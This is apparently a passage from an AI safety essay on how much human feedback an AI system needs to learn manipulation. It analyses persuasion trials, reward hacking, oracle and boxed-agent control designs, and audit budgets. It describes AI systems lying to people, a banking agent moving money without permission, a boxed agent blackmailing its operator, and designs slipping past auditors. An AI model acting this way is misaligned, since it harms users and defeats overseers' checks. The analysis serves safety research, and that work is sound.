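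Both counts are right, for different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a system could learn to manipulate people from nothing has to include the recordings, and on that count a model only means that the human data is collected earlier. Someone who limits a system's contact with people to protect them needs to know how much contact the system still requires. If the recordings already exist, the limit comes too late to affect them. A ban on contact would not have stopped the adversaries for the choice and response tasks from learning. In use, the choice-task adversary would still have needed each player's clicks as input, but the response-task adversary would not. The same issue arises on a larger scale with language models, which learn from an enormous record of what people have written to each other.

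Records take work to make, and better models need more of them. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained networks on three groups of 33 or 34 people each, who chose between two buttons to earn snacks. This was enough data for the networks to predict choices better than standard learning models. The more recent *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, about 13 times as many choices as the 484 players made. The size of the data set was crucial for improving on basic models.

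The more goals a model is used for, the fewer recorded people it needs per goal. In the trust game, one set of 232 recordings served two opposite goals, or 116 people per goal. For a hundred goals, it would be about two people per goal. A blind search keeps only the approaches that served its last goal, so it has to start almost from the beginning for a new one. Recording M people to build a model takes fewer people than blind search when M is smaller than the number of goals times the number of people a blind search needs for each. With 484 recorded people and blind searches that need at least 1,000, the model takes fewer people even for a single goal.

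Manipulation planned against one target can also work on others that no one modelled. Musaffar and colleagues replayed their trivia games to several language models, which divided the points in place of the human team. The assistant had planned its lies against people, but they also significantly lowered the score of every language model tested.

### When the search exploits errors in the model

A model saves interactions only where its predictions are right. A search often finds the places where they are wrong, because it picks the approach with the highest predicted success, and that prediction is often too high.

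Suppose a program has 1,000 approaches with an average success rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points. With a perfect model, it would pick the best one, which would succeed about 46% of the time if the rates follow a bell curve. If the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the approach with the highest predicted success rate has a predicted rate of about 53% and an actual rate of about 41%. With errors of 15 points, the predicted rate is 81% and the actual rate is 35%, hardly better than that of an approach picked at random. As the program considers more approaches, the predicted rate of the one it picks rises faster than the actual rate.

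The choice task shows a modest gap of this kind. The adversary got the network to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but people only 70%, so the gain over an even split was about three quarters of what the network predicted. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people in the recordings may have differed from those in the test. They also warn of *extrapolation error*. The network learned from ordinary games, and it predicts poorly in the unusual situations the adversary pushes players into. They kept the network small partly to limit this problem.

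A model can also be wrong in its basic assumptions. In the snack task, healthy people were less likely to press the same button again after it had just paid out. Basic Q-learning can't reproduce this, because in it a reward always makes the rewarded choice more attractive. An adversary trained on Q-learners would learn to use rewards to keep players at a button, when rewards would actually send them away. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran their Q-learning adversary against their network model of people, it got only 58.1% of choices onto the target. The adversary trained on the network model did no better against Q-learners, with 55.2%.

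The remedy is to test the results on people and retrain the model on how they react. Dezfouli and colleagues expect that repeating this will often lead to the desired behaviour, but each repetition requires new interactions. The number needed depends on how good the model already is. Testing 1,000 approaches on 15 people each, as in the earlier search for a strong exploit, takes 15,000 interactions. If a model ranks the exploit in its top ten, testing those ten takes 150 interactions. If the model ranks it 500th, a system that tests only the top ten never finds it, however many people it tests them on. That could easily happen with the users whose favourite colour was red, since only their own ratings showed that they were vulnerable.

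## Persuasion with no feedback, or with a few signals

A system that can't test its approaches on people has to rely on what it learned beforehand. Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about people, and researchers have measured how well these models persuade people with untested messages. Researchers have also built programs that learned a strategy game without any human data, then had them play with people.

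### Messages that nobody has tried before

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

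In the condition closest to zero feedback, participants had no conversation and only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The reported results imply that these messages moved agreement by about 7 points, although the models had seen no reactions to them. Conversations with the same models moved agreement 41% more for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The person's replies may explain some of that difference, but a conversation also contains more text.

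The researchers then measured how much the models gained from people's reactions. They used 56,283 conversations to train a *reward model*, a program that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to change their mind the most. The researchers also trained some models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

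| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Imitating successful conversations, with open models | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 |

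The reward model raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, so about a third of the final effect came from people's reactions. Commercial models moved agreement by roughly 10 points, and the reward model added only about 6% to that. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more similar replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

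These commercial models had already had some human feedback, however. Their developers had trained them in ways that outsiders can't see, and such training usually includes people's judgements of the model's replies. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the reward model added to any group of models. The trials therefore show how well models persuade without practice at political persuasion, but not how well they would persuade if nobody had ever rated their replies.

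*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first two of its four studies, the models moved agreement by 13.9 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public and 8.3 for elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

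Five to ten months later, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

The researchers hadn't trained any of these models to persuade, but they did use instructions that had worked well in earlier trials, so the models indirectly received a little information about how people had reacted.

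### Persuasion by volume

The models' advantage over debaters seems to come from how much they write. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of a debater's replies, about 50 words after a minute and a half, they did no better than debaters with eight hours of extra coaching. The limit reduced the models' checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims had larger effects, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

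If the number of relevant claims is what persuades people, a system may need to know little psychology to persuade them. A system that designs transit and knows a lot about tunnels and passenger flows could give its engineers more claims than they can check without knowing how engineers think, though it would still need to write in a language they understand. However, the participants in these trials were members of the public discussing politics, and engineers checking a design may be harder to overwhelm.

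Not all of this persuasion is manipulation, since someone who changes their mind because of true facts might have done the same on fair consideration. False claims are a clearer problem. In the most persuasive combination of conditions in the 2025 trials, 29.7% of the models' claims were inaccurate. In the 2026 trials, whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, so false claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly rather than the reason people are persuaded.

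### Predicting reactions instead of observing them

A language model could replace some human trials if it could predict their results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers. The predictions were right 78% of the time, but they were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Manipulation often relies on social norms, such as the expectation that people return favours. The models' training data may also have included the results of some of these experiments, and no such results would exist for a new exploit.

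*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) raises a further objection in its title. Simulated answers can have the same average and spread as real ones without showing how a message would change the real ones. A model might correctly predict that 10% of subscribers normally stay after clicking "cancel" but not how many more would stay because of a false countdown, which is the number a search for exploits depends on.

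*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* introduced Centaur, the best-known model built to predict human behavior. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) describes it as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained on over 10 million choices from more than 160 psychological experiments. It often predicts people's choices better than models that psychologists designed for a single task.

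*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts some participants well, but questions what this shows about human thinking. Accurate predictions would help someone searching for exploits even if Centaur's processing were nothing like human thinking.

Other critics have tested whether Centaur uses the task or mostly continues patterns in the person's earlier choices, a question that does matter for such a search. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) lists their tests, which include removing the task description and replacing the instructions with misleading ones. If Centaur mostly continues patterns, it needs a record of that person's choices, so it would be of little use before the first interaction.

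Practice on simulated people can carry over to real ones. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a simulated player kept about three quarters of its predicted gain when it played people. Williams and colleagues didn't test their chatbot on people, so their experiment doesn't show how much of its effect would carry over.

### Strong players that learned nothing from people

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and players need each other's support to advance, although only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves.

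Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA entirely by having it play against itself, without any human games to learn from. They first tested the method on a two-player version of Diplomacy, where DORA beat top human players with a luck-adjusted average score of 78%.

The results were different in the seven-player game, where equal players would each score one seventh, or 14.3%. The table shows how DORA and several programs that had learned from human games scored when one copy played against six opponents.

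| Program | Data from human games | Six opponents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | Used at the start of training | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| DORA | None | People | 13% |
| BRBot | Used to simulate the other players | People | 23% |
| Diplodocus (two versions) | Used throughout training | People | 26% and 27% |

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the games with people. Each program played 50 games against people who ranged from beginners to experts. Among the 43 players who played at least five games, DORA finished 32nd, and the two versions of Diplodocus finished first and third.

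DORA struggled because players have to coordinate, and they can do so in many ways. A supported attack works only if the supporting player names the exact move the attacker makes. When several moves would work equally well, a program that always expects one of them fails to coordinate with players who expect another. Two separately trained versions of DORA had the same trouble with each other. The first scored 7.5% when playing with six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% when playing with six copies of the first.

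DORA got worse at predicting human moves as its training went on. This wouldn't be a problem in a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a program can find a strategy that does well on average against any opponent without knowing how people play.

DORA's 13% has a standard error of 3 points, so it may still have been as good as the average person in the tournament, even though it used no human data and the game depends on cooperation. The no-press game has no conversation, so it doesn't test persuasion in words. Bakhtin and colleagues expect that a program trained only against itself with a free channel for messages would almost certainly not end up using English.

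DORA also couldn't work out its partners' habits and adapt to them, as a more general system might after a few turns. Its results show that a system can be skilled at a game without knowing people's conventions. They don't show how much contact with people a system with better general reasoning would need to learn those conventions.

Some exploits don't depend on conventions. A system could find the robot hand's trick through geometry alone, but it couldn't learn from geometry that a particular engineer trusts one colleague's signature.

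### Choosing among abilities that are already there

A few signals can make a large difference if they only have to choose between things a system can already do. For example, researchers in the 2025 trials wrote eight persuasion strategies in advance, and the models could follow all of them without further training. Picking one of the eight takes 3 bits. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence improved on the basic instruction by 2.29 points, about as much as the reward model added to open models after training on 56,283 conversations.

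Even so, 3 bits can take many interactions to obtain. The best strategy beat the second best by only 0.92 points. Suppose people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after allowing for their earlier opinions. By the rule of thumb for comparing two groups, telling these two strategies apart takes about 7,600 people for each, or about 60,000 for all eight. Showing that the best strategy beats the basic instruction takes only about 1,200 people per strategy. Finding a good strategy therefore takes far fewer people than finding the best one.

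Hackenburg and colleagues also selected human persuaders in this way. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 members of the public held 9,475 conversations, about eight each, and the researchers invited roughly the most persuasive tenth to the main experiment. The 87 who took part moved agreement by 7.2 points, compared with 4.7 for people who hadn't competed in the tournament. Selection probably explains only part of that difference, since the 87 had also practised and could earn larger bonuses.

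Selection works only if good options are among those proposed. In one Diplomacy position described by Bakhtin and colleagues, exactly two of a player's moves would break a strong opponent's defence, and choosing at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. Their program DORA improved much more when its training considered small changes to moves that were already good than when it considered random legal moves. Language models have a similar advantage over a program that shuffles words, because most of the messages they propose already make sense.

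### How 50 bits can unlock a million

In some cases, a system that observes 50 bits about the world can gain at most 50 bits of control over it. Imagine a lamp that is on only when two switches are in different positions. Someone has set one switch at random and hidden it, and the system controls the other. If the system can't see the hidden switch, the lamp will be on half the time whatever the system does. Seeing the switch gives the system one bit of information and adds one bit of control, because it can then turn the lamp on or off as it likes.

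A password can make the gain much larger. Suppose a system can send a million-bit message along with a guess at a random 50-bit password. A screen shows the message if the guess is right and only zeros if it is wrong.

1. Without any information about the password, the system guesses right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion.
2. Its expected control over the screen is roughly 1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰, or about a billionth of a bit.
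3. Once it knows the password, it can put any message on the screen, which gives it a million bits of control.

The 50 bits have added a million bits of control, or 20,000 for each bit observed.

This seems to contradict a limit that the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved in 2000. They measured control by how much a controller reduces uncertainty about a system's final state. By that measure, a controller that observes the system can outperform the best controller that doesn't by at most the amount of information it observes.

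The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Touchette and Lloyd's limit concerns how certain a controller can make an outcome, while control in the password example means how many different outcomes the system can choose between. The password adds a vast number of choices but doesn't make the screen much more predictable, because the screen is almost certain to show zeros without it. With the lamp, both measures give one bit.

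In some cases, persuasion could work like the password. Suppose an engineer approves, without reading further, any transit design that cites one particular safety standard. If there are 1,024 standards, identifying the right one takes 10 bits. A system with those 10 bits can get any design approved, including designs with far more than 10 bits of harmful detail.

If the engineer only says no, the system could need about 512 designs to learn those 10 bits. A single comment such as "this should cite the fire code" could be enough, but only because the system already knows what a fire code is and how to write a design. Similarly, a thief with a stolen bank password can empty the account only because the bank already has a way to transfer money and the thief knows how to use it.

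The password example shows that a few bits can produce large gains, but it doesn't show that people commonly have such passwords. The persuasion trials found little sign of them. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and in some versions also the participant's age, gender and politics. On average, this information added 0.43 points, and no version added more than 1 point. Political opinions may be hard to change with such information, or the models may have used it poorly.

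### Adapting to reactions without retraining

A language model can also use a few reactions just by reading them, without any change to its parameters. In the doctoral thesis *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) calls one result *in-context reward hacking*. The model improves its results on a stated goal while in use, and causes harm that the goal didn't mention.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets for a simulated account, aiming for as much engagement as possible. In the kind of loop Pan describes, the model posts a tweet, sees how it did, and rereads its earlier tweets and their results before writing the next one. Over successive rounds, the tweets became more engaging and more toxic. Nobody had trained the model on the results or told it that anger attracts attention.

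Telling GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets didn't stop this. When Pan repeated the experiment with the Claude 3 family, the problem was worse in larger models. It also appeared when four simulated accounts competed with each other.

In Pan's other main example, the feedback comes from error messages rather than people's reactions. A model acting as a banking assistant tries to pay a bill but gets an error message because the account doesn't contain enough money. It then moves money from another of the user's accounts without permission. In tests with simulated tools, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took more unsafe actions as they tried to get around more errors. Error messages can therefore lead a model to act against its user, even if nobody rates it.

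The tweet experiment used simulated readers, so it can't show how real people would have responded or how many reactions a model would need from them. Engagement is also not the same as manipulation. But the experiment does show that a ban on training with human feedback wouldn't stop a system from learning from that feedback, because a system that can read what people said about its earlier work can adapt during a single task. Pan recommends testing models over more rounds of feedback, because a one-round test would miss this behaviour.

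### How much a strong reasoner could work out

A system that reasons much better than today's models might need hardly any evidence about people. Yudkowsky defends a general version of this idea in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In the story, a civilisation receives coded images from another world, and its scientists use the years between images to work out a great deal about that world from very few of them. He adds that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame.

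He argues that human scientists are slow and wasteful with evidence, so the amount they used is a poor guide to how much is necessary. If the same applies to psychology, a system might learn to manipulate people from a handful of emails or a few rejected designs.

The main reply is that evidence helps only if it distinguishes between the possibilities. Suppose a system assigns a 50% probability to the claim that people hurry to avoid losses, and then studies the orbits of the planets. The orbits would be the same whether or not the claim was true, so the probability stays at 50%, however well the system reasons. Now suppose it reads a physics problem with the note "marks will be deducted for late answers". If such a note is three times as likely if people hurry to avoid losses as it would be if they don't, the probability rises to 75%.

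One short note can therefore be more useful than any amount of astronomy, which makes the reply less reassuring than it seems. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a sentence of 100 letters has about 100 bits. Identifying an exploit that is one in 1,024 takes 10 bits. Even a small amount of human writing has room for that information, but it may not contain it, since most of the sentence will be about physics.

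A strong reasoner might also make some progress without human writing. If it learned that people are evolved animals who can die, it could guess that they fear danger, care for their children and want the approval of their group. Those guesses would narrow the search for ways to manipulate them. But the system couldn't deduce a language, a bank's name or the custom of putting a countdown on a web page, because evolution could have led to many different languages and customs.

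DORA's results support the reply on this point. Its two copies learned from the same rules by the same method and still arrived at incompatible conventions, so neither copy could have worked out from the rules alone how people play. But the results could also support Yudkowsky. If there were 1,024 possible sets of conventions, an ideal reasoner would need only 10 bits to identify the human one, and might get them by watching a few turns.

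The persuasion trials suggest that persuasiveness doesn't rise steeply with a model's general ability, at least over the range tested. Among models given the same conversational training, ten times as much computing power added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness, and one version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which they believe are considerably larger. But all these models were trained on vast amounts of human writing, so the trials can't show how persuasive a strong reasoner would be if it were trained on very little.

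A direct test would start with a system that had learned only from formal problems, such as proofs and simulated physics. Researchers would give different copies increasing amounts of human writing, from one page to a library, and measure how well each copy predicted or persuaded people it had never met. If performance improved sharply after a few pages, that would support Yudkowsky. Slow improvement would suggest that keeping human data away from a system protects people even if some of it leaks in. Such a system would be hard to find, because the strongest general reasoners so far have learned from human writing.

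## Feedback that remains when a system is cut off from people

Even a system that had learned only from proofs and simulated physics would get some feedback from people once they began to use its work. Suppose developers train the transit designer without a single human rating. The engineers who look at its designs can still influence it in at least four ways:

- They reject a design that looks wrong, then debug the system until it stops producing designs like that.
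- They train several versions and keep the one whose designs they like best.
- They adjust settings, such as how long the system searches, until the results look right.
- They save the designs that cities adopted and put them into the training data for the next version.

These are all forms of *outer-loop selection*, in which people choose which systems, versions or outputs to keep. The inner loop is the training, which here uses no human reactions.

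*Thoughts on Human Models* points out that repeatedly rejecting and debugging designs favours those that fool the engineers, because engineers fix only the flaws that someone notices.

Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than pressure inside the loop because it acts less often. A system with a model of its judges can check every candidate design against that model as it works, perhaps millions of times, while engineers might reject only a few designs a month.

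Choices between versions of a system can add up even when people make them rarely. Picking the best of eight versions provides up to 3 bits of selection, so doing it four times provides up to 12. That could turn a one-in-4,096 output into a typical one, if the versions differ in how often they produce it and each new version inherits the tendencies of the last one chosen. A single choice can also reflect a month of reactions from the whole team.

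Saved outputs affect the system only once per version, but they can include thousands of examples. The effect may be small, since Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate successful conversations and this didn't significantly improve them. But if the logs include the engineers' comments, the next version also learns what these engineers look for.

### Selection that rewards influence on users

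Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop can bring out behaviour that the inner training doesn't reward. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means that a system changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender meant to predict clicks can become more accurate by improving its predictions or by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. The incentive to drive them away is "hidden" if the training method can't respond to it.

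Their outer loop was *population-based training*. Many copies of a learner train side by side, and at regular intervals the program replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

In one test, a learner played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowered the next round's reward by a full point. The inner training loop optimized only the current round's reward, so it should have taught the learner to defect. Without an outer loop, it almost always did. When population-based training was added as an outer loop, learners often cooperated, and they did so more with larger populations and more frequent selection.

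One reason for the effect is that selection after several rounds favours learners whose earlier moves are paying off. But the effect appeared even when selection followed every round. The researchers think this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is already benefiting. Selection can then favour long-term behaviour even though nothing in the program calculates long-term results.

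Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top for one type of reader, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Readers who liked the top article also became more likely to return. Twenty recommenders, each with its own copy of the readership, learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected the most accurate ones.

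Selection improved accuracy faster, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The readership typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Selection increased these shifts only in recommenders more than 60% accurate and reduced them in less accurate ones.

The outer loop supplied much less information than the clicks. Choosing which four of 20 recommenders to drop and which four to copy provides at most about 23 bits. Between selections, the 20 recommenders see a total of 200 clicks, each on one of ten article types, and these provide up to 664 bits. By this count, selection provided about 3% of the feedback, but it still changed what happened to the readers.

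The readers were simulated, and the researchers built the shifts in their interest and loyalty into the simulation. The recommenders learned from clicks, so they still had simulated human feedback, but the inner training left out their influence on future readers. The experiment shows that selection can reward such influence even when training doesn't, but not how strong the effect would be with real people.

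Population-based training also has more control over a learner than most outer loops do, because it copies everything the learner has learned as well as its settings. Developers who only adjust settings influence the learner less directly.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. If a learner gives up reward now for more later, the later reward goes to whichever learner comes next. This nearly eliminated the problem in the game, but it didn't work on the news site. They think it is unsuitable there because each copy's readers change in different ways, so the best recommendations differ between copies.

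### What 200 audits can carry

Suppose the engineers audit 200 designs and accept or reject each one. Their verdicts carry at most 200 bits, or about 94 if they reject one design in ten. Both figures far exceed the 20 bits needed to identify a one-in-a-million exploit. But the audits can't select for an exploit unless the system proposes one, or something close to one.

The table shows how much this depends on the hit rate. It assumes that the hit rate stays the same throughout.

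| Hit rate | Chance that 200 audits include an exploit | Audits that keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | About 51,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 512 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 51 |
| 1 in 100 | 87% | 5 |

A budget of 200 audits gives good protection in the first row and almost none in the last, so developers can't tell whether a budget is safe until they know the hit rate.

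The hit rate may also rise during the audits, because debugging changes the system. Suppose it starts at one in a million and doubles after every 20 audits. The chance of encountering an exploit within 200 audits is then about 2%, a hundred times higher than in the table. If the rate doubles after every ten audits, the engineers will almost certainly encounter one. That takes 19 doublings, which require 19 bits of selection, less than a tenth of the 200 bits that 200 verdicts can carry. The rate can keep doubling like this only if partly misleading designs already pass more often than honest ones.

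The 200-bit limit also assumes that the engineers give only verdicts, and do not write comments or decide which part of the program to change.

The audits can't show the hit rate. An exploit is a design that the engineers wrongly approve, so 200 approvals look the same whether the system produced no exploits or 30. To measure the hit rate, developers need a separate group of evaluators with more time or better tools. If these evaluators examine n designs and find no exploits, they can be 95% confident that the hit rate is below about 3/n. To keep the chance of an exploit in 200 audits below 5%, the hit rate has to be below about 1 in 3,900. To establish that, the evaluators would have to examine about 11,700 designs and find no exploits, which is nearly 60 times as many designs as the engineers will audit.

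Developers must also not use the evaluators' findings to choose between versions. If they keep whichever version does best in this evaluation, they start selecting for designs that fool the evaluators too.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

Some designs try to remove the reward for influencing people. Several of them are for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume the worst: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. Their *counterfactual oracle* works as follows:

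1. People ask about something that a machine can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle answers. With a small probability, an "erasure" happens, which means that nobody will ever read the answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automatic system waits for the true value and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

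The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. With a suitable scoring rule, such as a penalty equal to the square of the error, it does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the answers people read would do better to predict 10.5, because the profit would then be 10.5 (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5). The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on the answers nobody read, but not on the answers people read.

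Under this design, people's reactions to the oracle's answers don't affect its reward, but they can still affect the outer loop. People read most of the answers and may adjust or replace the oracle if they find them unconvincing. Developers could limit this if they compared oracles only by their scores on erased answers. The outcomes also contain information about people, since share prices depend on how investors behave.

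The oracle learns only from erasures, which makes learning slow. If one question in 100 leads to an erasure, 500 learning episodes require 50,000 questions. The questions must also have outcomes that a machine can measure even when nobody has read the answer. If people ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to test the treatment even if the answer is erased. Nobody may then ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would start predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

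*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the answers depend on how well that model describes a world in which nobody reads them. The paper explains that such predictions are useful because people who ask about future risks want to prevent them, so a good warning should turn out to be false once people act on it.

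Armstrong and O'Rourke assume in their safety argument that nothing can manipulate the automatic scorer. Their argument also covers only behavior that the reward encourages. Krueger and his co-authors point out that a system may still do something by accident when it has no incentive to do it. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to look for manipulative answers, but if one in 100 of its ordinary answers happened to be an exploit, people would still encounter one quite soon.

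### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can choose only from a list of answers that people believe are safe. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". For longer answers, developers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. People read the answer, act on it and see what happens, then reward the oracle.

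This design limits what the oracle can say but not how people can react. In one example, a funder wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. It funds the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, a judgement that can be entirely subjective. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the design can handle many such questions if the oracle knows enough about people and their future reactions. Kumar and Garrabrant want to keep that kind of knowledge out of a system.

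A list of 32 answers offers protection because it allows only 32 approaches, few enough for developers to examine in advance. If none is an exploit, no amount of feedback will help the oracle find one. If the developers have missed one, the oracle can find it within 32 interactions by trying each answer once. They could easily miss an exploit that looks harmless. For example, "cite the fire code" is an exploit if an engineer approves anything that cites it.

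A prediction can also cause the outcome it describes, for instance when an oracle says a share will rise and investors buy it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it.

Short answers greatly limit what the oracle can do. Suppose developers trust only messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second half. Otherwise, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could also spread such a message over several answers, so its reward must depend only on its next answer. At 5 bits per answer, a transit design of a million bits would take 200,000 answers, and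 someone would have to check each one separately.

### A sealed room with an operator inside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a different kind of isolation. Its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent displays text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. The agent chooses actions only to maximise its reward in the current episode.

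The agent's actions cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the agent has received all its rewards for that episode. It therefore gains nothing by seeking money or power outside. In some early episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that the agent can learn, but this happens less often as the agent has less left to learn.

During an episode, the room removes outside events as a source of reward but leaves the operator's reactions. An operator who gives one reward a minute for eight hours gives 480, twice the number of thumb ratings in a round of the therapy training by Williams and colleagues. A program could give the rewards for simple tasks, but Cohen and his co-authors expect to need a person for harder ones, such as proposing a research agenda. They say a person in the loop only widens the range of tasks and is not a safety measure.

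They acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give a convincing solution, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether it is. They don't consider this deception dangerous, because the agent has no ambitions outside the room, so people can fix the problem by trial and error. If the operators discover that a convincing solution was wrong, they understand the problem better and can ask for a new proposal and then for the best argument against it, becoming better judges with each round.

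But this trial and error is also outer-loop selection, because each round removes the faults that the operators find and leaves the ones they miss. The process improves the solutions only if the operators learn to recognise faults faster than selection makes the remaining faults harder to see. A bad transit design could also harm a city even if the agent that produced it had no interest in the outside world.

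Cohen and his co-authors take blackmail more seriously. The agent could demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside. They argue that it can act outside only through the operator, who can prevent it from carrying out the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. They also doubt that threatening a global catastrophe would be the agent's most believable option.

The agent might also conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, and trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes that number. To prevent this, the design favours models of the world that use little memory during an episode. This works if modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory, which the researchers assume.

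*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves that with a large enough penalty on memory, the agent will very probably stop having outside ambitions at some point, but it does not prove when. It offers only informal arguments about the period before that. One is that the agent should learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and should learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The algorithm would also need far too much computation to run in practice.

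Selecting among agents with an outer loop could undermine their focus on one episode at a time. In experiments by Krueger and his co-authors, an outer loop that selected among learners led them to act for reward in later rounds, even though they were trained to care only about the current one. If developers kept the copies of a boxed agent that received the most reward over many episodes, they might favour copies whose early answers had made the operator easier to please.

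### Caps on the number of queries

Developers can also limit how many times a system may interact with people. Under a cap of 200, the system still gets the first 200 reactions. The transit designer's dozen engineers, each reviewing weekly, would reach that cap in about 17 weeks.

A cap on interactions mainly prevents blind searches for weak exploits. If a system needs 15 people to recognise even a strong exploit, 200 interactions let it test only 13 approaches. But a cap doesn't prevent persuasion by the first message, which can work without any earlier testing, as it did in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues.

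A strict cap on audits protects people from designs that mislead them, but its main drawback is that it lets more ordinary mistakes go unnoticed. With a hit rate of 1 in 100, engineers can run at most five audits if the chance of an exploit is to stay below 5%. Five audits have a 59% chance of missing a fault that appears in one design in ten, while 200 audits would almost certainly catch it if the engineers can recognise it.

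The cap should cover the total number of audits across all the versions that developers compare or build from one another. If they allow 200 audits per version, try ten versions and keep the best, their choice draws on 2,000 audits even though no version exceeded its limit. The cap should also limit how much each reaction can contain, since a page of comments may teach a system more than 200 yes/no verdicts would. However, engineers who can only accept or reject a design cannot explain how to improve it.

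### Filtering people out of the training data

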